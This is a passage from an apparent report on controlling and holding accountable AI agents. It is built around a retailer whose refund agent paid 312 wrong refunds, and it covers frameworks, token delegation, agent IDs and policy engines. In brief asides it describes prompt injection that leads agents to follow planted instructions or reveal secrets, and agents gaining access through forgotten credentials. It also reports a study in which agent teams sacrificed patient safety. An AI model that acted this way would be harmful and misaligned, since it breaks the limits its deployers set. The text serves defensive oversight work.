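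The standard has 13 principles across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists operators among the standard's intended users, alongside vendors and companies that integrate systems. The retailer could therefore use it both when choosing a vendor and when running its agent.

In the maintenance phase, organisations install updates promptly, monitor performance, review logs and look for anomalies that may indicate misuse or new threats. They also reassess security after a major update, as Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, the logs cover both system and user actions so that an organisation can investigate incidents.

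This would have helped the retailer more than the SSDF, provided that somebody reviewed the logs often enough.

The standard is still about security, however. The catalogue entry from EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body, describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Like NIST's planned overlays, the standard may therefore fail to cover mistakes that involve no attacker.

### What providers must build in beforehand

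Secure development still matters a great deal for runtime accountability, because many controls are hard for a deployer to add later. For example, if the support agent never recorded which recall notice led to each refund, the retailer cannot recover that information by adopting a new policy.

The SSDF covers much of the necessary preparation. It recommends that producers build software that can connect to a customer's existing systems for managing logs, identities and access. The draft of version 1.2 adds an example of letting administrators control what the software logs and how long it keeps the entries. This control could matter if the agent deleted its logs after seven days by default and the retailer discovered the wrong refunds in its monthly accounts.

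Safe defaults can also make it clearer who authorized an agent's actions. A provider could ship the agent with a refund limit of zero, so that it could not issue refunds until someone at the retailer set a limit. If the default were €200, the retailer might leave it there without deciding that €200 was right.

Records of components and changes help establish what was running. If the provider replaced the model on Monday and the mistakes began on Tuesday, an up-to-date bill of materials would show the replacement. The SSDF also suggests tying every code change to an individual account. If the provider keeps the refund limit in a configuration file and tracks changes to it the same way, the retailer could find out who raised it from €50 to €200.

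Runtime controls are software and can have ordinary bugs. For example, the check on the retailer's €200 limit might fail to block larger amounts written with a comma. The SSDF is well suited to preventing and fixing such bugs, but the deployer still has to decide which controls to use. NIST's control overlays may help with that choice once they exist.

### Agents that write software

Agents can also write software, which makes them part of the development process as well as something to secure. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code. They assume that producers should evaluate all code for vulnerabilities and other problems before use.

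This works for a coding agent whose output is a file that can wait while a reviewer reads it, automated tools scan it and the person in charge of the code decides whether to reject it. The retailer's refunds go out without that pause unless the retailer requires a person to approve them first.

A coding agent may also be able to install components or delete files while it works, and reviewing the finished code will not restore a deleted file. The SSDF's practices for development environments help because they include minimal permissions and continuous monitoring of privileged access. They are less useful for establishing who did what if the agent works through a programmer's account, because the agent's changes will then be recorded as the programmer's.

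Some agents write code and run it immediately. The retailer's support agent might write a short program to sort 500 complaints and run it a second later, leaving no time for a person to review it. The provider could have other software scan the program first, or run it where it cannot reach the payment system. These protections would have to be in place before the agent started work.

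## Governance frameworks written for agents

In 2026, governments and researchers began to publish frameworks specifically for AI agents, all of them voluntary. These frameworks contain much more guidance on individual actions than the AI RMF does, but there is little evidence so far on how well it works.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it was the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces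 New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The framework has four "dimensions": limiting risk before deployment, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users to use agents responsibly.

The work on limiting risk begins by distinguishing an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). The retailer's support agent has a fairly small action-space, since it can only look up orders, read notices, request refunds and write to customers. But it has a lot of autonomy, because it decides alone whether a refund is due.

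The deployer then estimates how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent can change data rather than only read it, if it can reach outside systems, or if its actions are hard to undo. Mistakes become more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks and more agents working together. Several of these risk factors apply to the refund agent, since it sends money outside the company through another vendor's agent. IMDA adds that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent. Recall refunds may be one of them, because a recall is either in force or not.

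If the retailer still wants an agent, it should set limits that software enforces rather than rely on prompt instructions. A payment tool that rejects any amount over €200 is more reliable than a sentence telling the agent to stay below €200. In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent with a ceiling on the total it can transfer in each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The retailer capped each refund but not the total. A ceiling of €5,000 a day on recall refunds would have stopped its agent after at most 27 mistakes.

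Inside the organisation, IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups:

- Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and which data they can reach.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams set the security rules and look for weaknesses.
- Users follow the usage policies and report problems.

At the retailer, the product team would have to explain why no alarm went off during the 40 minutes, and the leaders would have to explain why they let an agent pay customers based on its own reading of a notice.

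When dealing with outside suppliers, deployers are advised to settle obligations in contracts and ask for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a vendor can't provide these features, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. This is sound advice for a bank, but a small retailer may not have the bargaining power to follow it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most agent developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Where a contract leaves a gap, deployers are advised to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, but this doesn't help a retailer that has already lost €56,160.

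The organisation deploys the agent gradually, for instance to experienced users or in low-risk systems first. It sets thresholds for alerts, such as too many repeated tool calls within a certain time, and decides in advance what each alert triggers. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. The organisation also reviews the system again after changes such as a new model, a modified tool or a shift in business conditions.

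The framework is much more specific than the AI RMF about which agent acted and for whom. Each agent should have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

### The Berkeley profile

In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity released the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. It adapts NIST's AI RMF, keeping the four functions and adding guidance for agents, but it is not a NIST document.

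The framework by Madkour and colleagues improves on the AI RMF most in who, or what, can stop an agent. Manage 2.4 of the AI RMF calls for people who can deactivate a system. Madkour and colleagues add automatic emergency shutdowns for when an agent reaches data outside its authority or crosses a risk threshold, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The shutdown can be partial, so the retailer could remove the agent's ability to request refunds but let it keep answering questions. Staff would then have to find the cause before restoring that ability.

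The profile also advises buyers to write safeguards for agents into their contracts and to require vendors to disclose how autonomous a product is. Because a full record of an agent's work can amount to surveillance of the people the agent deals with, Madkour and colleagues recommend logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and setting a maximum time to keep them.

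The Stanford Law School commentary *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile's checkpoints come too late. Some trigger after a certain number of calls or a certain time without supervision, and by then the agent may already have made the decisions that matter.

A late checkpoint can still be worth having. Suppose the retailer pauses its agent whenever it issues 50 refunds within ten minutes, when the usual number is about 28. The pause would come about three minutes into the mistake, after roughly 23 wrong refunds totalling €4,140. This would be 93% less than the actual loss.

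The other main objection in Stanford Law School's commentary, which is harder to answer, is that shutting down one agent does not recall the tasks it has already given to others, such as refunds waiting in the payment vendor's system. The commentary recommends approval before sensitive actions and controls that extend to every agent involved. Both recommendations come from its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, so the author is not a neutral judge of what the Berkeley profile lacks.

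### Guidance from six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Of the two American agencies, the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

It is the most cautious of these documents. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Whether the refund agent qualifies depends on whether the retailer measures risk per refund or per day. A single refund of €180 is a small risk, but an agent that can pay €200 up to 4,000 times a day can pay out €800,000 daily.

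The agencies' most useful addition is their call for a central decision point that uses policy to check whether each action is within the agent's authority. Many systems check permissions only when the agent starts. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained earlier, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Stored permissions can also cause problems without an attacker. If the retailer cut its refund limit from €200 to €50 at noon, an agent with stored permissions might keep issuing €180 refunds all afternoon.

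Several other recommendations are just as concrete:

- The organisation keeps a registry of its agents, compares it regularly with the agents actually running, and denies access to any that are missing from it.
- Agents cannot change their own permissions, and any authority they pass on has an expiry time and a recorded history.
- Agents have no means of writing to the logs about them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest that several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve when the stakes are high. This is less convincing for the retailer, because three agents built on the same model could all misread a badly worded notice, and their agreement would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

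### A draft profile and an academic proposal

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has another agentic profile of the AI RMF in draft. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the main NIST, ISO and EU documents, classes such work as a community proposal, so a company that follows the Alliance's profile cannot claim to be following NIST's own guidance on agents.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) is an academic proposal based on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. These principles are familiar from other AI policies, but the paper turns the first two into specific records. When an agent starts, the system stores its objectives, permissions and policies. While the agent works, the system keeps one journal of its actions and another of its decisions, including the sources it used and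 any human approvals. The retailer would then have a record linking each refund to the recall notice behind it, which the general frameworks do not call for.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an agent that answers customers' e-mails, and they make clear that this is neither a real deployment nor an evaluation. In the example's activity log, a language model determines whether the condition for human approval has been met. This is a weakness, because the person may never receive the request if the model is wrong.

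### Matching oversight to autonomy

All of these documents treat autonomy as a matter of degree. As people approve fewer of an agent's actions, deployers have to rely more on other controls, such as fixed limits, detailed records and automatic shutdowns. Deployers should give an agent little autonomy at first and extend it as the agent proves reliable.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or only observe. The refund agent presumably passes refunds over €200 to a person, which would put it at the third level. But all 312 mistakes were below that limit, where people only observe.

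Companies have devised their own risk scales. Dayos, a software company in one of the Singapore case studies, sorts requests to its IT-support agent by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these in biweekly audits. The agent needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and does not handle the riskiest 10%.

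The table applies four of these scales to the refund agent. The placings are judgements, since none of the schemes uses this example.

| Scale | Likely place of the refund agent | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA: four levels of human involvement | Third level overall, fourth for refunds up to €200 | Approval above the limit, monitoring and later audits below it |
| Berkeley profile: L0 (direct human control) to L5 (the user only observes) | L4 or L5 | Emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions based on roles |
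| Cheng and colleagues: assisted, collaborative, supervised, governed | Governed, if written policies and records are in place | Continued monitoring, with a return to closer supervision if performance falls |
| Dayos: three tiers of request | First tier if the retailer can recover payments, second if not | Biweekly audits in the first tier, approval of every refund in the second |

The retailer would have quite different controls depending on which scale it used. The Berkeley profile would give it a shutdown mechanism that could stop the mistake early. Dayos's first tier would give it an audit that might come days after the money had gone, and its second tier would have people read 4,000 requests a day. The Singapore framework can support more than one level of control, because it lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval but also describes agents that need approval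 only for large payments.

The problem is partly that a single level describes the whole agent, while the danger comes from one kind of action. It would be more sensible to let the agent handle ordinary returns alone and give recall refunds a lower ceiling or an independent check. Dayos's method allows this because it grades types of request.

Giving an agent more autonomy as its track record grows also has a weakness. After 100 days, the refund agent might have paid 400,000 refunds correctly and qualified for independence by any reasonable standard. If none of those refunds involved a cancelled recall, the record would be very weak evidence of how the agent handles one. Brookings Institution's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* describes a 2025 workshop where experts met to discuss the wider problem that gaps in measurement make it hard to assess an agent's risk and choose suitable safeguards.

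### What organisations have tried

Most of the practical experience comes from the case studies in the Singapore framework. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company, reports that its agents cut the time needed to complete a questionnaire from more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes. These benefits come from using agents, and none of the case studies gives an error rate or a figure for losses before and after the company added controls.

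In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began a gradual rollout of coding agents, first to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Constant requests for approval were a burden, so GovTech let users run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where some commands no longer needed a person's consent. The rollout is evidence that staged deployment is workable, but not that the framework was influential, because it started three months before Singapore launched the framework.

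MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades its agents on five levels of autonomy and reviews the higher levels more strictly. It is installing software that enforces written policies on running agents, and will not allow the highest levels until the software is ready. For now, MSD restricts agents supplied by outside vendors to the vendors' own platforms. The retailer could not copy that rule, because its support agent has to pass work to another company's agent.

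Google and Singaporean agencies also tested agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. In one test, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included unnecessary personal details. In another, an agent sometimes followed planted instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. The testers found these faults because they logged the agent's reasoning at each step and designed attacks around its specific job, both of which the framework recommends. These findings are probably the best support for any of the framework's advice, though they concern testing and not the control of agents in daily use.

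Much of the guidance remains general. The Singapore framework makes users responsible for "ethical and responsible usage of agents", and the six agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability in their policies but don't explain how. Koch's method is a helpful test of such guidance. Software can apply a rule that denies access to unregistered agents, and an auditor can check whether it did, but neither is possible with "responsible usage". These documents also come without outside audits like those required by AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents.

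### New frameworks or extensions of old ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for handling agents within existing cybersecurity frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. Organisations already know how to limit access, monitor systems and respond to incidents. A separate scheme for agents could leave two teams each assuming the other is in charge.

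Existing frameworks are also recognised in laws and contracts, and a new one would take years to gain that recognition. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports, for example, that Colorado's original AI Act allowed companies to rely on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The case for new frameworks is that the old ones were not designed for agents. Cheng and colleagues point out that neither NIST's framework nor the ISO standard sets out how to govern a running agent as its autonomy increases. The six agencies concede that controls designed for people do not always transfer to agents. For example, an employee who received 312 recall claims in 40 minutes would probably ask a colleague what was going on, so a company may never have needed a written rule for that situation.

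Both sides are partly right, but they mostly address different parts of accountability. The frameworks that organisations already use can easily cover named managers, vendor contracts and incident procedures. Checks on each tool call, expiry times on delegated authority and a shutdown that reaches every connected agent need new, specific guidance. The Berkeley profile shows that an existing framework can include such guidance, so the two approaches are less opposed than the debate suggests.

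The number of frameworks is becoming a problem. A company that follows NIST already has the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF and more than 200 suggested actions in the generative AI profile. The documents on agents add several scales of autonomy that don't match, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) adds another scheme based on autonomy, authority and consequence. According to PPC Land, Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent terminology makes it hard to harmonise recommendations. If the retailer's two vendors use different scales, it cannot tell from their labels which of its agents has more autonomy.

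Some of this overlap adds little work, because one good registry or log can satisfy several frameworks at once. It becomes wasteful when staff are describing the same agent in four formats and nobody has time to install a cap on refunds. Gekker and colleagues observe that cost, integration and a lack of organisational capacity can delay security measures even where solutions exist. A retailer with one engineer to spare would do better to build the cap first and fill in the other formats later.

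## Identifying the agent and whom it acts for

Singapore's framework calls for a separate identity for each agent, and the six cyber agencies call for a registry of agents. Neither measure helps much unless, when an agent requests a payment, other software can check its identity and whose authority it is acting on.

Security engineers divide this problem into identification, authentication and authorisation. Identification gives each agent a unique name. Authentication confirms that whoever presents the name is entitled to use it. Authorisation determines what the holder of the name may do. When the retailer's support agent requests a refund of €180, it presents its name and uses a secret key to prove that the name is its own. The payment goes ahead only if the agent with that name is authorised to refund that amount. The scaffolding handles the key, and the model should never see it, because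 a prompt injection could get the model to reveal anything it has read.

### From registration to payment

The retailer first registers the support agent in a directory, with the head of refunds as its owner. Booth and colleagues list the SCIM standard as one way to create, update and revoke such entries across many systems. If the head of refunds leaves the company, somebody else has to become the agent's owner, or it will keep working without one.

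Next, the agent needs a way to prove its name. If it used a password stored in a file, anyone who copied the file could pose as the agent. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, removes the need for a stored password. A program such as SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks which software is asking and where it is running, then issues a signed credential that might last an hour. The scaffolding fetches a new credential before the old one expires. The credential is good evidence that the retailer's approved software is running, but not of what the model inside it will decide.

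The credential identifies the agent but does not authorise it to spend money. That authority comes from OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar application read someone's calendar without receiving their password. An authorisation server issues a token, a signed digital permit that other services can check. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth is designed on the assumption that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. If a company uses OAuth unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's own token, so services cannot distinguish it from that person, or holds a permanent key with far too much access.

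Token exchange addresses the impersonation. The agent sends the server its own credential and the token of the person it works for. The server returns a new token that names them separately, usually with the person in the *sub* (subject) field and the agent in the *act* (actor) field. For the support agent, the person is the head of refunds, who may personally approve refunds of up to €2,000. The customer should not be named in that field, because a customer can ask for a refund but has no authority to spend the retailer's money.

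Finally, the support agent has to involve the payment agent. It should not hand over its own token, because the payment agent could then request €200 on any order. Instead it asks the server for a narrower token that covers only this payment, and passes that on. The payment agent exchanges this token, along with its own credential, for a version that names the payment agent as the current actor. In simplified form, the two agents' tokens would contain the following:

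| Field | Support agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority (*sub*) | The retailer's head of refunds | The retailer's head of refunds |
| Who is acting (*act*) | Support agent | Payment agent, with the support agent recorded as the previous actor |
| Who should accept it (*aud*) | The retailer's own systems | The vendor's payment service |
| What it allows | Look up orders, request refunds up to €200 | Pay €180 once, on order 48213 |
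| When it expires (*exp*) | After 15 minutes | After 2 minutes |

The authority has shrunk from €2,000 to €200 and then to one payment of €180. A thief who stole the payment agent's token could trigger only that payment, provided the vendor refuses tokens it has already seen.

Short token lifetimes also limit how long an agent can continue after its owner withdraws its authority. During the retailer's mistake, the support agent issued 7.8 wrong refunds a minute. If the payment vendor accepted the agent's own 15-minute token without checking back with the retailer, the agent could still make up to 117 wrong refunds, worth €21,060, after the retailer stopped renewing the token. If every payment needs a new token, the server can refuse the next request.

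The head of refunds appears in both tokens because they set these terms, perhaps months ago. They may know nothing about order 48213.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It has five areas of interest:

- Identification: access systems can tell agents from people and manage what each agent may do.
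- Authorisation: organisations grant rights to agents and enforce decisions about access.
- Access delegation: each agent has a link to the particular user it acts for.
- Logging and transparency: records connect actions to the agent that took them.
- Tracking data flows: the organisation keeps track of where an agent's prompts and input data came from, and uses this when deciding what the agent may do.

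Data tracking would probably help the retailer most. Work in the other four areas could establish beyond doubt that a registered agent made 312 permitted payments, but only the data trail would lead back to the recall notice.

The concept paper also leaves basic design questions open, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. NIST intends to build the project in a laboratory from commercial products and then publish a practice guide.

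NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, described how companies are skipping established identity practices to get agents running quickly. Many people give an agent their own login. If a clerk called Maria had given the support agent her login, the retailer's records would show that Maria paid 312 refunds in 40 minutes.

Other companies give an agent a static API key, a long password that software uses to call a service. The key does not prove who is calling, and it often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token can also fail to prove who is calling if any holder can use it. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

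Agents worsen the older problem of overly broad access. A clerk who can open the whole order database will probably look only at the order in question, but an agent may try many routes to its goal. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions might find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Standard OAuth permissions can be as coarse as "refunds". The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more specific permissions, such as one limited to the amount and order number in the payment agent's token.

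Developers like to run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent can then reach everything the developer can, and the company struggles to keep a central list of its agents. NIST suggests confining these agents to a sandbox or a tightly controlled harness.

A commenter from Atsign, which sells an identity system for agents, replied that people take these shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance will not change this. This is a fair criticism of much of this work. NIST accepts that the secure path must also be the easy one for consumers. It promised another post on principles for durable design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

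### IDs that outsiders can check

The retailer's directory is useful inside the retailer, but researchers have also proposed ways for outsiders to identify an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one conversation with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. The ID contains a unique identifier and can include or link to other information, such as the deployer's name, safety certificates and past incidents.

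Identifying instances would help the retailer investigate. If each complaint has its own conversation, the 312 wrong refunds came from 312 instances. The cause would then more likely be something they all shared, such as the recall notice, than a single conversation that an attacker had taken over.

An ID is only useful if others can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: someone alters the ID in transit, forges an ID in another organisation's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two fairly well. To prevent the third, the deployer has to bind the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. A payment service might limit how often agents without IDs can make requests, but such agents should still have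 access to services.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that would let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. The person issues a signed credential that describes the agent, the person and the limits on what the agent may do.

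The receiving service can then enforce the limits too. In South and colleagues' example of an agent that books a flight with authenticated delegation, the booking service stores the traveller's card and refuses any charge above the traveller's limit. If the traveller instead typed the card number into the agent's instructions and asked it to keep to a budget, the budget would depend on the agent following that instruction. They also propose turning permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules that people can audit.

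Identifying agents also reduces their users' privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that today's API tokens do not identify the same entity across different services. This makes investigations harder, but it protects a person whose agent reads about a medical condition on one site and asks for insurance quotes on another. If the agent had one permanent ID, the two companies could match their records.

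Chan and colleagues propose letting deployers reveal different parts of an ID to different parties, and suggest that identifying the user may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. They concede that a company that learns the user's identity could pass it on, and that a data breach or legal investigation could expose the ID. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for a person's work and private life. The retailer could do something similar by replacing the name of the head of refunds with a code that only the retailer can match to a person. The payment vendor needs to know that the retailer authorised the refund, but doesn't need the employee's name.

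### Outside agents, borrowed logins and long chains

These methods work best when one organisation controls everything. Suppose a customer's own agent asks the retailer for a refund. The retailer did not register this agent and cannot inspect its software. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project, though later work may cover them. Until a better method exists, the retailer can treat the agent like an anonymous caller, asking for the order number and refunding only the card used for the purchase.

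Companies that know each other have an easier time but must still trust each other's systems. If the retailer accepts the payment vendor's credentials, it depends on the vendor's staff to keep their keys safe and their directory correct. In a comment on NIST's August post, someone from Hushmesh, another company working on identity, argues that these dependencies accumulate as organisations combine agents. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, is among the organisations working on verifiable trust for agents.

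Consumers often give an agent their password, and the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. If an agent orders six coats that the customer says they never wanted, the shop's records will show an ordinary purchase by that customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST says this work is in its early phases.

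Long delegation chains are harder still. If A₀ is the set of actions open to the person at the start and Aₙ the set open to the nth agent, then authority should never grow along the chain:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to validate the whole delegation chain and would require explicit consent for each delegation. It also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the length of a chain. The existing token-exchange standard includes earlier actors only for information, and services are to base access decisions on the current actor. Consent at each step could become a burden, since people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

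Sub-agents can together exceed a spending limit even if none of them has more authority than the agent that delegated to it. Suppose the support agent may spend €5,000 a day and divides its work among three sub-agents. If it gives each of them a daily limit of €5,000, together they can spend €15,000 a day. To prevent this, the authorisation server or the payment service would have to keep a running total for the whole group.

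The systems companies have installed also lag behind the standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that users and agents expect detailed results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

### A valid token for a wrong refund

The main objection to all this work is that it solves the easier problem of identifying the agent. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the web's new identity layer will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. In response to NIST's August post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies similarly argues that before any action with serious consequences, a system should also establish that the agent has authority for that specific action, and should do nothing if it cannot.

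Tokens can carry more specific authority than this suggests. The payment agent's token covers one order and one amount, and expires after two minutes. If the support agent had tried to refund €2,000 or sent the payment to the wrong service, a correct check of the token would have stopped it.

But the objection holds for the retailer's actual mistake. All 312 payments could have had perfect tokens, because nothing in a token shows whether a recall is still in force. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a statement of intent would not have helped either. The agent would have truthfully declared that it was paying a recall refund.

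Another commenter on the August post raised the problem of an agent that changes course while it works, for example by switching tools or finding another route to its goal. The agent may then act outside what its owner intended, even though every identity is known and every individual permission is valid. Identity vendors have noticed the demand, and McConvey (2026), in *AI agents expose the gap between identity and authority*, reports that Darwinium, Raonsecure and PlainID are moving beyond authentication towards continuous trust and authorisation.

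Identity is still necessary, because software can't apply the support agent's limits to a request unless it can identify that agent as the sender. Identity also helps after an incident. If the tokens show that the retailer's own agent requested all 312 refunds, investigators can spend less time looking for a stolen password and start examining why the agent treated the refunds as due.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

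Every agent in a team can have a name and a defined job without any of them checking the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Srinivasan and colleagues chose these goals so that no program could meet both. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

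In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not talk to each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

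Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, and try to fix it. The table gives the average gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

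| Set-up | Gain over the basic team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file, including other coders' work. This worked well on average but unevenly on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable set-up added a document in which the manager stated the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible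 for safety.

The evidence comes only from Claude models, and a Claude model also judged from the transcripts which agents had tested the program or avoided responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less clearly in the news task. Still, the failure of shared responsibility is striking because many companies would probably try it first.

The retailer's two agents are also a small team, and neither has the job of asking why recall refunds have suddenly jumped. The retailer could give that job to a third agent, with a person answerable for its work. The safety lead in the experiment could change anything its teammates had written, but the retailer's third agent could not halt the vendor's payment agent unless the contract allowed it.

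## Checking each action against written rules

The retailer's support agent had a valid identity and stayed within its limit, but neither prevented the mistake. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent, checks every proposed tool call against written rules and allows, refuses or escalates it.

When the support agent requests a refund of €180, the engine intercepts the request before it reaches the payment agent. It looks up the agent's identity, authority and actions so far, along with any relevant facts from the rest of the company. The engine then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person, and records the decision. After a refusal, the agent usually receives a reason and can try something else.

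### The decision as a function

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

- *A* is the agent, including its owner, its purpose and the tools it may use.
- *P* is the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken on this task.
- *s* is the action it now proposes, with details such as the amount.
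- *Σ* is the shared state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as the total refunded across the company in the past hour.

The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. Most rules are simple enough to return only 0 or 1. If several rules apply, the engine combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The organisation sets two thresholds for *v*. The action goes ahead if *v* is below the lower one, and the engine blocks it and ends the task if *v* is above the higher one. In between, the engine pauses the agent and gives it a hint or asks a person. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The formula also treats the rules as independent, which exaggerates the risk if all ten are triggered by the same fact.

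Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to always give the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun any decision from the log. They treat ordinary access control as a special case in which the policy considers only the agent and the type of action. They don't count an instruction in the agent's prompt as a policy, because it cannot stop an action.

The paper has no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind. The engine's scores are still rough measures of severity. Turning them into real probabilities would require a large collection of agent records in which people have marked the violations, and nobody has one yet.

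### Why history matters

The €200 limit depends only on the proposed action, so it passes all 312 refunds. Suppose the retailer also caps refunds at €5,000 an hour for any one product. Before each payment, the engine adds the new amount to the product's running total:

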